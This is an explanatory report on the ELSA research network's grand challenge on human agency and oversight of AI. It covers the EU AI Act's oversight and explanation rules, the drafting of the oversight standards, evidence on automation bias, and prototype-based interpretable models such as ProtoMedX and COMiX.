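# Human agency and oversight: a grand challenge of the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA)

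## What ELSA is and what its grand challenge asks

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a research network funded by the European Union from September 2022 to August 2026. It brought together universities, research institutes and companies that work on the security and safety of machine learning. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinated the network under the computer scientist Mario Fritz. Its 26 founding members came from eight countries and included the University of Oxford, the University of Helsinki and the Swiss arm of the chip company NVIDIA.

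ELSA organised its work around three large research problems, which it called grand challenges. Two were mostly technical: making AI systems robust against attack, and training models jointly without exposing private data. The third, on human agency and oversight, combined computer science with law. Its question was how people can continue to understand, control and contest AI systems' decisions.

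A bank that uses AI to score loan applications illustrates the main terms. Human agency is people's ability to make informed decisions of their own when AI systems are involved, and both the loan officer and the applicant can lose it. Human oversight means that somebody monitors the system and has the power to intervene, override it or stop it. An officer who signs off every loan is a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision the system makes or supports. Having a human in the loop guarantees little by itself, because an officer with many files to clear may simply follow the score. Relying too much on a machine's output in this way is called automation bias. *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the ELSA network's strategic research agenda, warns that a system that imitates people well may lead them to trust its predictions even when it is wrong.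 Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the understanding, authority and time to change the outcome. The applicant may also want to contest a refusal, which means having it explained or reviewed.

### The grant and the two names

ELSA won its funding through call HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-03, under Cluster 4 (Digital, Industry and Space) of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. In the call text, listed in the Commission's research database CORDIS as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the Commission asked for a network on "safe and secure AI" that would cover three topics. One was human agency and oversight "in terms of system security and safety", including human-readable explanations that help people detect, prevent and recover from harm. Only two consortia applied for the indicative budget of €9 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Horizon Europe (2021–2027)*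 (2021).

The EU contributed €7,434,059 under grant agreement 101070617, according to *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in Finland's national research portal, Research.fi. CISPA's share was €3,430,875, nearly half. The entry gives no amount for the seven British and Swiss members, which CORDIS classes as partners that contribute to the work without having signed the grant agreement. Lancaster University's *ELSA* explains that Lancaster led the human agency and oversight challenge with the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The EU grant therefore does not appear to have paid these three British members directly.

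The phrase "human agency and oversight" predates the call. In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. The call's three topics closely match the first three. The expert group wanted AI to "support human autonomy and decision-making", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a page from ELSA's sister network TAILOR, explains that users therefore need the knowledge and tools to understand a system and, where possible, to challenge it. The Commission's call narrowed this scope to security and safety, and ELSA widened it again to rights, democracy and the rule of law.

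The grand challenge has two names, which can mislead readers of the project's documents. In the grant's description on CORDIS, ELSA distinguished a research programme, "human agency and oversight", from a grand challenge, "Human-in-the-loop decision making: Integrated governance to ensure meaningful oversight". By August 2023 the agenda used the programme's name for the grand challenge as well. The work was the same, and Plamen Angelov, a professor at Lancaster, led it as the project's work package 3. The older name describes the ambition better because it includes integrating technical methods with governance. But "human in the loop" is too narrow for the subject, which also includes regulators, courts and people who never use the system that makes decisions about them.

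The founding report of the challenge uses the challenge's older name. Its lead authors are Angelov and his Lancaster colleague Dmitry Kangin, with Umang Bhatt, Karen Yeung and Rotem Medzini. On the agenda's record in Zenodo, an open repository, ELSA (2023) lists the report as one of three from which it compiled the agenda.

### Six research challenges

The agenda divides the grand challenge into six research challenges. The first is interpretability, or whether people can follow how a model reaches its output. ELSA wanted researchers to explain existing opaque models, such as the vision transformers now common in image recognition, and to build models that are interpretable by design, with decision steps a person can read. This helps with control because an overseer who can see why a system reached its output has some chance of spotting a bad reason. ELSA also expected transparency to have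 drawbacks. For instance, it can conflict with privacy, because an explanation may leak information about the data used to build the model.

Disentangled learning is a less demanding approach that aims to split a model's decision into separate factors, each meaningful to a person. A developer might program a robot's movement as a combination of walking straight and jumping, each of which can be adjusted separately. An image generator might offer separate controls for a face's hair length, facial hair, smile or frown. ELSA concedes that such a model may remain opaque inside, but the person still gains agency because she can shape its behaviour by setting the factors.

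Engineers usually train a model on a fixed dataset and must retrain it when the data change. Lifelong learning would let the model adapt to a continuing stream of data, ideally in real time. ELSA counts this as a type of human-in-the-loop machine learning on the grounds that people outside the training system control the stream. That stretches the term, because choosing what a model learns from gives people real influence but doesn't enable them to catch a particular wrong decision. A model that keeps changing is also harder to oversee than a fixed one.

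Federated and multi-agent systems also make human oversight harder. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A hospital that contributes to a shared diagnostic model, for example, cannot inspect the other hospitals' scans, so it may be unable to trace an error to its origin. In a multi-agent system, several models or machines each produce part of a decision. ELSA proposed to study the trade-off between the safety and security of these systems and their transparency.

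The part of ELSA's agenda on meaningful human oversight focuses on institutions rather than methods, and proposes no algorithm. ELSA writes that AI systems should remain "our servants and not our masters". It attributes the difficulty of ensuring this partly to the technology, which is fast, opaque, partly random and often built on data of uncertain origin and quality. It attributes the rest to the number of organisations in the supply chain, which leaves no single one answerable for the result. ELSA's researchers were to study existing and planned regulation, interview regulators and other stakeholders, and make recommendations to European policy-makers.

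The rule of law is the last and broadest of the six. Systems that operate remotely, opaquely and at scale can manipulate people or interfere with their rights before any court or authority notices. ELSA adds that malicious users of large language models could damage the trust that strangers need to cooperate. At the time, ELSA members were helping to write a technical standard on explainable AI, though the agenda calls the effectiveness of such instruments "unknown and unproven".

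### From understanding to oversight

The technical and legal work are based on the same argument. People who use a system or are affected by its decisions must be able to understand why it produces its outputs, both in general and in the specific case, and to rely on it to keep working in line with that understanding. Otherwise, they can't reliably predict what it will do, and meaningful oversight becomes impossible. The system may then repeatedly violate the values that democratic societies profess. ELSA concludes that deploying models in real-world settings cannot be called "safe and secure AI" until the models are interpretable enough for their users.

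On this view, effective law requires interpretability research. Someone must also have the legal power to act on its findings, and ELSA complains that ethical principles have had far more attention than the institutions that would enforce them. Taken literally, this view disqualifies almost every large model in use, since ELSA itself describes the interpretability of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) as an unsolved problem.

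The word "impossible" is too strong, because people do oversee things whose workings they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. They knew from experience what it did, at what dose and with what side effects, and they could stop the treatment. Someone overseeing an AI system could similarly have a record of its errors on different kinds of cases, an alarm for unfamiliar inputs and a working off switch. ELSA endorses much of this elsewhere in the same agenda. Where developers cannot get a formal guarantee (a mathematical proof that a system has some property), it recommends "extensive and systematic testing", backed by redundancy and monitoring. In its account of disentangled learning, ELSA also describes people as having agency over a model they cannot see into.

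ELSA states that no set of tests can cover every situation that, for example, a self-driving car may meet in traffic. The comparison with aspirin also makes AI testing seem more reliable than it is, because a tablet doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas a developer may retrain a model after the tests or a hospital may start using it on different patients. Test results also don't show whether a model is right in a particular case. A radiologist who knows that a classifier is right on 95 scans out of 100 still doesn't know whether it is right about the scan on her screen. A good estimate of the model's uncertainty would help her, and she could use it without understanding the model's reasoning.

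To contest a decision, by contrast, the rejected loan applicant needs to know what counted against her and whether it should have, and a record of the system's past accuracy doesn't provide this. Lancaster University says people must be able to judge whether outputs are "normatively justified based on reasons rather than being determined stochastically". The argument is therefore strong where someone must justify a decision to the person it affects, but overstated where the task is to notice that a system is failing and stop it. It also depends on what "understanding" means. ELSA sometimes uses the word for being able to follow a model's logic and sometimes for being able to predict what the model will do, and testing a model's behaviour can provide a good deal of that ability to predict.

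Conversely, people who understand a system may still not oversee it well. An officer with forty files to review has no more time for each one when the model is perfectly readable. ELSA largely takes for granted that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. This is one of the assumptions examined in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a September 2025 report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data.

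### Robots and deepfakes

ELSA tied its research to six fields of application, or use cases, and assigned two of them, robotics and multimedia, to this grand challenge. In *ELSA meeting in London yields important results on the control of AI*, Angelov explained to Theobald (2024) that linking human involvement to specific applications was meant to define the problem more precisely.

The robotics case concerns machines that work around people, and the agenda's example is a robot doing kitchen tasks in a home. The robot has to anticipate people's movements so that it can keep its distance and move slowly near them. It also has to take instructions about what to do (fetch the object from the shelf and put it on the table) and how to do it (put it on the side where the user normally sits). It should show the user what it has learned and what it is about to do, so that she can object before it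 acts. PAL Robotics, a Spanish member of the network, supplied its TIAGo robot for tests in real settings.

In the multimedia case, the task is to tell generated images from real ones. The link to human agency is less obvious here, but people who cannot tell whether a picture is genuine cannot make an informed decision based on it. ELSA names journalism, forensics and content moderation as the areas most exposed. A detector is also a classifier, though, so a moderator who reads the verdict "fake" has the same problem as the loan officer with the score. ELSA responded by focusing on the clues that reveal a particular generator. It also suggested scoring detectors against human judges on the same images, partly to find out how to combine the two.

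For both cases ELSA built a benchmark platform, a website where researchers download data, submit their methods and compare results. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the platform had been running since June 2023, and by February 2024 it had datasets and metrics for all six use cases. Deepfake detection also had a full competition. *Distinguishing Multimodal DeepFakes from Natural Images* (Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2023) describes the challenge and its benchmark. The University of Modena and Reggio Emilia developed the dataset with the Italian defence company Leonardo. Entrants presented the best submissions at DFAD, a workshop in Seattle whose chairs included Angelov and Kangin.

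In ELSA's published code for the robotics competition, participants use federated learning to train robot policies (the rules that turn what a robot senses into movement). In one example, 20 of 400 simulated clients take part in each round. This is a sensible test of learning from many robots without pooling their data, but that was the subject of the privacy challenge. Federated training does not address the kitchen robot's duty to explain its plan to the person next to it.

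### From the first report to the end of the grant

The first periodic report covers September 2022 to February 2024. According to CORDIS, the human-oversight team had by then defined its grand challenge with the wider research community and used workshops and interviews to study the practices and assumptions behind AI certification. It had also developed interpretable models that compare each new case with stored typical examples, called prototypes. The network as a whole had published more than 120 papers, and it asked for at least one more year.

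The Commission agreed. ELSA's funding had been due to end in August 2025, but Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, announced twelve more months and reported that over 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA. Fifteen new members joined later in 2025. *ELSA Expands*, by ELLIS, the European association of machine-learning researchers on which ELSA was built, names fourteen of them. Ten of those are in Austria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine, which had no founding members. The last general assembly took place in Saarbrücken, on 5–7 May 2026 according to ELLIS's *General Assembly*, and the grant ended on 31 August.

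Several projects were meant to continue parts of ELSA's work. In *ELSA*, a slide presentation from the network's last year, Angelov lists four: ELLIOT, an EU project on multimodal foundation models; ELLE, a training network still in negotiation; another EU bid under review; and a German application in preparation. None can be identified from the list as a successor to the grand challenge on human agency and oversight.

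ELSA does not seem to have updated the agenda, although it had promised on Zenodo to do so constantly and Angelov's slides still describe the agenda as "to be updated 2025". In October 2025 the Zenodo record held only version 1.0, dated 31 August 2023. ELSA's fullest public statement of the challenge therefore dates from when the AI Act was still a proposal and GPT-4 was the newest model ELSA had to consider.

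## The AI Act's oversight rule and the standards behind it

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, a year after ELSA published its agenda. It makes human oversight a legal duty only for high-risk systems, the most strictly regulated AI that it permits. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. Others are high-risk because they affect the safety of products, such as medical devices, that are already regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, a software company might be the provider and the bank the deployer.

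### What the provider must build

The AI Act's oversight rule is Article 14, which has five paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 14*). Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

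Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 is the core of the rule. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

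- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

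This is less than ELSA asked for in its agenda. Overseers must know what the system can and can't do and what its output means, but not necessarily why the model produced it. Researchers have offered prototype models as one way to comply, but the law doesn't require any particular kind of model. The wording on automation bias is even weaker, since the provider has to help the overseer stay aware of the tendency but doesn't have to show that she resists it.

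Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

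### The bank's duties and the applicant's rights

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer's role in oversight. The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list does not include time. A court might interpret "support" to include it, but the article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and a bank that gives each officer too many files could argue that it was using that freedom.

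The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation, but a bank counts as meeting this duty if it follows the internal-governance rules of financial services law.

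Suppose the scoring software treats an applicant's two years of full-time study as unemployment, and the bank refuses her a loan. Under Article 14, the software company should have warned the bank if the model was unreliable for people with gaps in their work history. It should also have shown the loan officer how to read the score and given her a way to override it. Under Article 26, the bank should have trained the officer and let her approve a loan despite the score. The officer might then have noticed the mistake. If she didn't, the applicant can invoke Article 86.

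activeMind.legal's *Article 86* reproduces the wording. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of an Annex III system (other than one used in critical infrastructure) and must have legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must also consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A useful answer would tell the applicant that the score weighed heavily and that a gap in employment had pulled it down. She could then send the bank her university records.

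The bank would not have to look at them, because Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but not to a review. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a second step, a complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The explanation would need to give her enough detail to recognise a breach, for instance that nobody had effectively overseen the system. BEUC wants official guidelines to spell this out, and warns that the right to an explanation may otherwise become a formality. Even then, the authority's task is to enforce the AI Act, and Article 85 gives it no power to grant her the loan.

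The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives applicants more rights when a decision rests solely on automated processing. Its Article 22(3) lets them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice applied the GDPR's right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case BEUC summarises. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually used to profile her. BEUC argues that Article 86 of the AI Act should carry the same meaning because it uses similar words. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it doesn't add a second right to an explanation where the GDPR's applies.

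Involving a loan officer can therefore leave the applicant worse off. If the officer makes the decision, the applicant may lose the GDPR right to contest it and keep only the right to an explanation. Her best argument for keeping the right to contest would be that the officer just followed the score. The EDPS describes this kind of decision-making as in effect equivalent to automated decision-making, though it says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

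### New dates, same wording

In the summer of 2026, EU legislators postponed most of these duties, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

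The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 14, 26 or 86, but several of its other provisions affect them. A system on the market before the new date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model. If the bank's software first went on sale in November 2027 and its design never changed significantly, the officer and the applicant could wait indefinitely for the rules to apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

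Legislators also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. High-risk systems are still subject to the stricter requirement in Article 26 that overseers be competent and trained.

The rules for products could change more. The Commission may limit the application of Article 14 where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Machinery moves to its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by August 2028. Robot makers may therefore find their oversight duties there instead of in the AI Act.

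The postponement covers only the part of the Act that contains the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Article 86, which is in a different part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change it. On a literal reading, the applicant already has a right to an explanation. But the bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

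### From "effective" to a technical standard

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it gives no test of effectiveness. The EU leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its request under the AI Act covers ten areas, including human oversight, and each finished standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to comply. Providers may choose another route, but they must then show for themselves that their design meets the law.

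A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, is writing the oversight standard. Oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency, and comments on that draft closed in November 2024, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. Oversight now has its own document, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October as the end of the public enquiry in Germany (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a companion standard on quality management as published and the oversight standard as still in development.

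The draft's table of contents shows roughly how the committee wants to add detail to Article 14. It lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Providers would consider how quickly a person has to react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and what to do when nobody could intervene in real time. The draft has separate functional requirements for "disregard", "override" and "reverse", which Article 14 puts in one sentence. Its clauses on remote biometric identification cover technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

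The most interesting heading is "Testing for automation bias", because the law mentions only awareness. But the subject gets less than a page, compared with about two for biometric identification. The standard is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to DIN's project description. It may require the software company to plan for an overloaded overseer, but the bank decides how many officers to employ. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on Article 26, which could help with this.

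The explainable-AI standard that ELSA members were helping to write in 2023 belongs to the IEEE, an international engineering association. Designers may find it useful, but following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only European standards written at the Commission's request can do that.

### Who should write the standards

ELSA was sceptical of this arrangement before the Act became law. It noted in its agenda that the proposed Act placed "considerable faith" in standards, certification and assurance from "non-state actors", though nobody knew whether these were effective or legitimate. These doubts are separate, because a committee might write a standard that works well and still lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable.

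ELSA researched the question mainly through workshops and interviews on AI certification. The later policy contributions it listed in an April 2026 presentation concern general-purpose models and Article 50, which covers transparency, including the labelling of AI-generated content, but not Article 14.

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at Birmingham and a lead author of the grand challenge's founding report, took the second doubt further in 2025 with Patricia Shaw, who heads the consultancy Beyond Reach. Both had experience of the standard-setting process. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal for two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI would keep the standards meant mainly to make products work together or to set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission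 would preside over the drafting of standards that are politically contested or set the provider's interests against other people's, and would issue them as "common specifications". Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's high-risk standards in this second group. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape the present drafts to suit themselves, with too little public scrutiny or participation. The proposal is partly the work of an ELSA researcher, but it can't be called an ELSA result because the university mentions neither ELSA nor any funder in its announcement.

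Other critics have objected to secrecy and haste. In May 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of experts on the drafting committee, and the dispute went to the European Ombudsman. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track for delayed standards, in which a small group would finish the drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

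CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the measure as exceptional and temporary. The working groups still see each draft, and the public enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. But if the enquiry goes well, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version. A flaw that a consumer group finds at that stage could therefore remain in the first version companies use.

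There is still a good case for the existing process. Yeung and Shaw themselves accept that it works well for interoperability and basic safety, and much of Article 14 looks like ordinary safety engineering. A committee of engineers is well placed to specify a stop button or a safe state. The Commission also has some control. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the Commission will check every standard it has requested before the public enquiry. The Commission can also decline to cite a standard in the Official Journal. Handing the work to the Commission would not by itself involve the public, and starting again in 2025 would probably have meant more delay.

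The oversight standard involves both technical questions and value judgements. Deciding how many wrongful refusals an officer may miss before her oversight stops being "effective" means judging who should bear the harm from mistakes, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. The Commission could set the threshold in common specifications, which the Act already allows, and leave the technical requirements for the stop button to the committee.

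### Does mandated oversight work?

Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works, because no provider has to comply with it before December 2027. The best evidence comes from earlier cases of people supervising machines, several of which the EDPS collected in its 2025 analysis. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

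Article 26 addresses the problem at Ofqual by requiring that overseers have authority, but the Durham officers had authority and it made little difference. Training may not be enough either. In a 2023 experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

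The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate mistaken assumptions, so they don't show how often oversight fails. But they make it hard to believe that a competent person with an override button is enough. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's advice treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and design the interface to make people think. It also wants systems to hand over cases they can't handle, which requires a built-in mechanism. Experiments on withholding AI output test one version of this handover.

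Regulators will need a way to tell real oversight from nominal oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), which acknowledges no ELSA funding, describes a range of options with a checklist at one end and an experiment at the other. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had training and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but a bank could pass even if its officers approve whatever the score suggests. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period and researchers measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

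An invented example shows why the measurement matters. Suppose a scoring system gets 50 out of 1,000 applications wrong. The loan officer catches 20 of these errors but also overrules the system in 4% of the 950 cases it got right, which adds 38 new errors. The bank now makes 68 wrong decisions instead of 50. This arrangement would still pass a checklist, or a test that counted only the errors the officer caught.

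Langer and colleagues point out that experiments take time and expertise, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack a right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Loan decisions are also hard to check because a bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

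Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems the wrong condition for running one, because the worst case is a checklist result that is clear but false. It would be safer to require at least one experiment for each type of high-risk use, with planted errors that the overseers don't know about, and to use checklists for routine audits in between. A small bank could hardly run such an experiment alone, but a large provider could run it once and share the results with its customers.

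### When the system acts for itself

Article 14 fits systems that give a person an output and wait for a response better than it fits AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many steps with software tools. An agent processing a loan might request documents, query a credit register, correct an entry and write to the applicant before a loan officer looks at the file. If she has to approve each step, she loses most of the time the agent was meant to save and will probably start approving without reading. If she sees only the final recommendation, she may never learn that it depends on a mistaken entry.

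Stopping an agent is also harder than stopping a machine. A robot arm can halt in a safe position, but an agent stopped midway may have corrected only half of a register or already sent a letter. The law's "safe state" would have to include a way to undo what the agent has done.

"Agentic AI" appears in the Omnibus only in a list of technologies for which assessment bodies can seek approval, and Article 14 has no special rule for it. The draft standard's alert-triggered and retrospective measures may suit agents better than constant supervision. Retrospective review is a reasonable safeguard for reversible steps, such as a draft letter or a provisional score, but if a refusal would make an applicant lose a house, a person has to check it before the agent acts.

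## Models built so that people can read their decisions

People who check an AI system's outputs need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Most researchers working on this train an opaque model first and explain its outputs afterwards, or "post hoc". Grad-CAM, for example, produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a classification, and SHAP scores each input by its contribution. These tools work with existing models and don't reduce their accuracy, because they leave the models unchanged. But the explanation comes from a second calculation that only approximates the model's own. A heatmap also shows which parts of the image mattered, but not why. If it highlights the lowest vertebra in a spine scan, the doctor still can't tell whether thin bone or a metal screw led to the diagnosis.

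In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation consists of the steps that produced the output. Lancaster University prefers this approach because people can use those steps to check the system's reasoning. It based its work on prototypes, which it describes as combining the flexibility of deep learning with the transparency of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The group already had a prototype-based classifier called xDNN, which Angelov and Eduardo Soares had published in 2020, two years before ELSA began.

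### Classifying by comparison

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, made comparison with stored prototypes popular in image recognition. Most later models follow roughly the same steps:

1. A neural network converts the image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the image or its parts.
2. The model measures the distance *d* between these features and those of each prototype. ProtoPNet converts the distance into a similarity score, which Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, write as log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)], where ε is a very small number. The score is high when the features almost coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart.
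3. The model chooses a class, for example that of the closest prototype or the winner of a weighted vote.
4. The user sees the prototypes that counted most.

*ProtoMedX* (Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues, 2025) classifies bone health by a weighted vote. The model takes the three closest prototypes and gives each one, at distance *d*, the weight *w* = e^(−*d*/τ), where τ sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance. It divides each weight by the total of the three. The model predicts the class with the largest combined share and uses that share as its confidence.

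Suppose τ is 0.2 and a patient's spine scan has the neighbours below (the numbers are invented). Osteopenia is bone density below normal but not low enough to count as osteoporosis.

| Prototype | Diagnosis | Distance | Weight | Share of vote | Share without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 0.20 | 0.368 | 54% | – |
| B | Osteopenia | 0.35 | 0.174 | 26% | 44% |
| C | Osteopenia | 0.40 | 0.135 | 20% | 35% |
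| D | Normal | 0.50 | 0.082 | – | 21% |

The model answers "normal" with 54% confidence. A radiographer looks at prototype A and notices metal screws in the spine. Metal makes bone look denser on this kind of scan, so she doesn't trust the prototype's "normal" label and removes it from the model. Prototype D moves into the top three, and the answer changes to osteopenia with 79% confidence. With an opaque model, she could have overridden this diagnosis, but the fault would have stayed in the model and could have affected later patients.

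Removing A also affects every other patient whose scan resembles it. Before relying on the repair, she would have to rerun the model on patients with known diagnoses.

### Matching parts of an image

COMiX (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025), a model that ELSA partly funded, compares parts of images. It builds on a B-cos network, in which a unit's output is large only if the input **x** points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights **w**. The output is ‖**x**‖ · ‖**w**‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two, and a higher B shrinks the output more when they are poorly aligned. For any given image, the whole network reduces to a single matrix multiplied by that image, so researchers can calculate how much each pixel contributed to each feature.

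COMiX first finds the training image most similar overall to the new image and uses its label as a provisional guess. It then selects the features that best distinguish that class from the others. For each of these features, it looks up the training images with the closest values, and the most common label among them becomes the prediction. The user sees regions of the new image next to the matching regions of training images. In one example, COMiX correctly identified a Bombay cat by matching it with seven Bombay cats and a boxer dog. A hospital could replace the training images with its own trusted collection without changing the method.

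Sivaprasad and colleagues tested COMiX on six standard image collections, including birds, cars, pets and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On all six, it was between 2 and 5.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary vision transformer (74.3% against 78.9% on ImageNet). On birds, it beat ProtoPNet in three of four comparisons, by up to two points. But Deformable ProtoPNet, an improved version of ProtoPNet, has a published score of 86.4% on birds, against 74.0% for COMiX.

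The results on explanation quality are mixed. One test, C-insertion, adds an image's pixels in order of their rated importance and tracks how the prediction responds. Higher scores are better, and COMiX scored 0.737, while the best of six heatmap methods scored 0.495. The reverse test, C-deletion, removes pixels, and lower scores are better. COMiX had the worst score of the seven methods, 0.121, while the best was 0.110. The heatmap figures come from an earlier paper, so the methods may differ in their underlying networks as well as their explanations.

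Sivaprasad and colleagues also prove that two images with the same explanation must get the same prediction. They assume that every matched training image has the same label as the provisional guess, so the proof doesn't cover the Bombay cat, which had a dog among its matches.

Sivaprasad and colleagues cite Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that people "fully understand" high-risk systems, and argue that post-hoc explanations cannot satisfy current legal needs. Both claims go further than the Act's wording. The researchers also report no test with users, so it is unknown how much COMiX contributes to the understanding that Article 14 does require.

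### Bone scans

ProtoMedX, developed with ELSA funding, uses prototypes to classify a patient's bone health as normal, osteopenia or osteoporosis. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues used spine scans from 4,160 patients of Britain's National Health Service and eleven items from each patient's record, such as age, weight and previous fractures. The scans came from DEXA machines, which measure bone density with low-dose X-rays. The model learns six prototypes for each class. During training, it periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest real patient, so that the doctor sees an actual case.

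ProtoMedX correctly classified 89.8% of patients held out of training, or 87.6% when it used scans alone. ProtoPNet reached 64.1% on the same data, and earlier bone-health models reached between 62.9% and 75.7%. ProtoMedX was weakest on osteopenia, where it missed about one case in five.

For comparison, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained an opaque network to predict the T-score, the bone-density measure doctors use for diagnosis, and it reached 87.8% accuracy. Prototypes therefore didn't reduce accuracy here, but most of the prototype model's lead over earlier models doesn't depend on them.

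The practical need for the model is less clear. The correct diagnoses in the dataset come from applying cut-offs of −1 and −2.5 to the T-score, which the DEXA machine already calculates. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that some clinics have only ordinary X-ray equipment, but did not test the model on ordinary X-rays.

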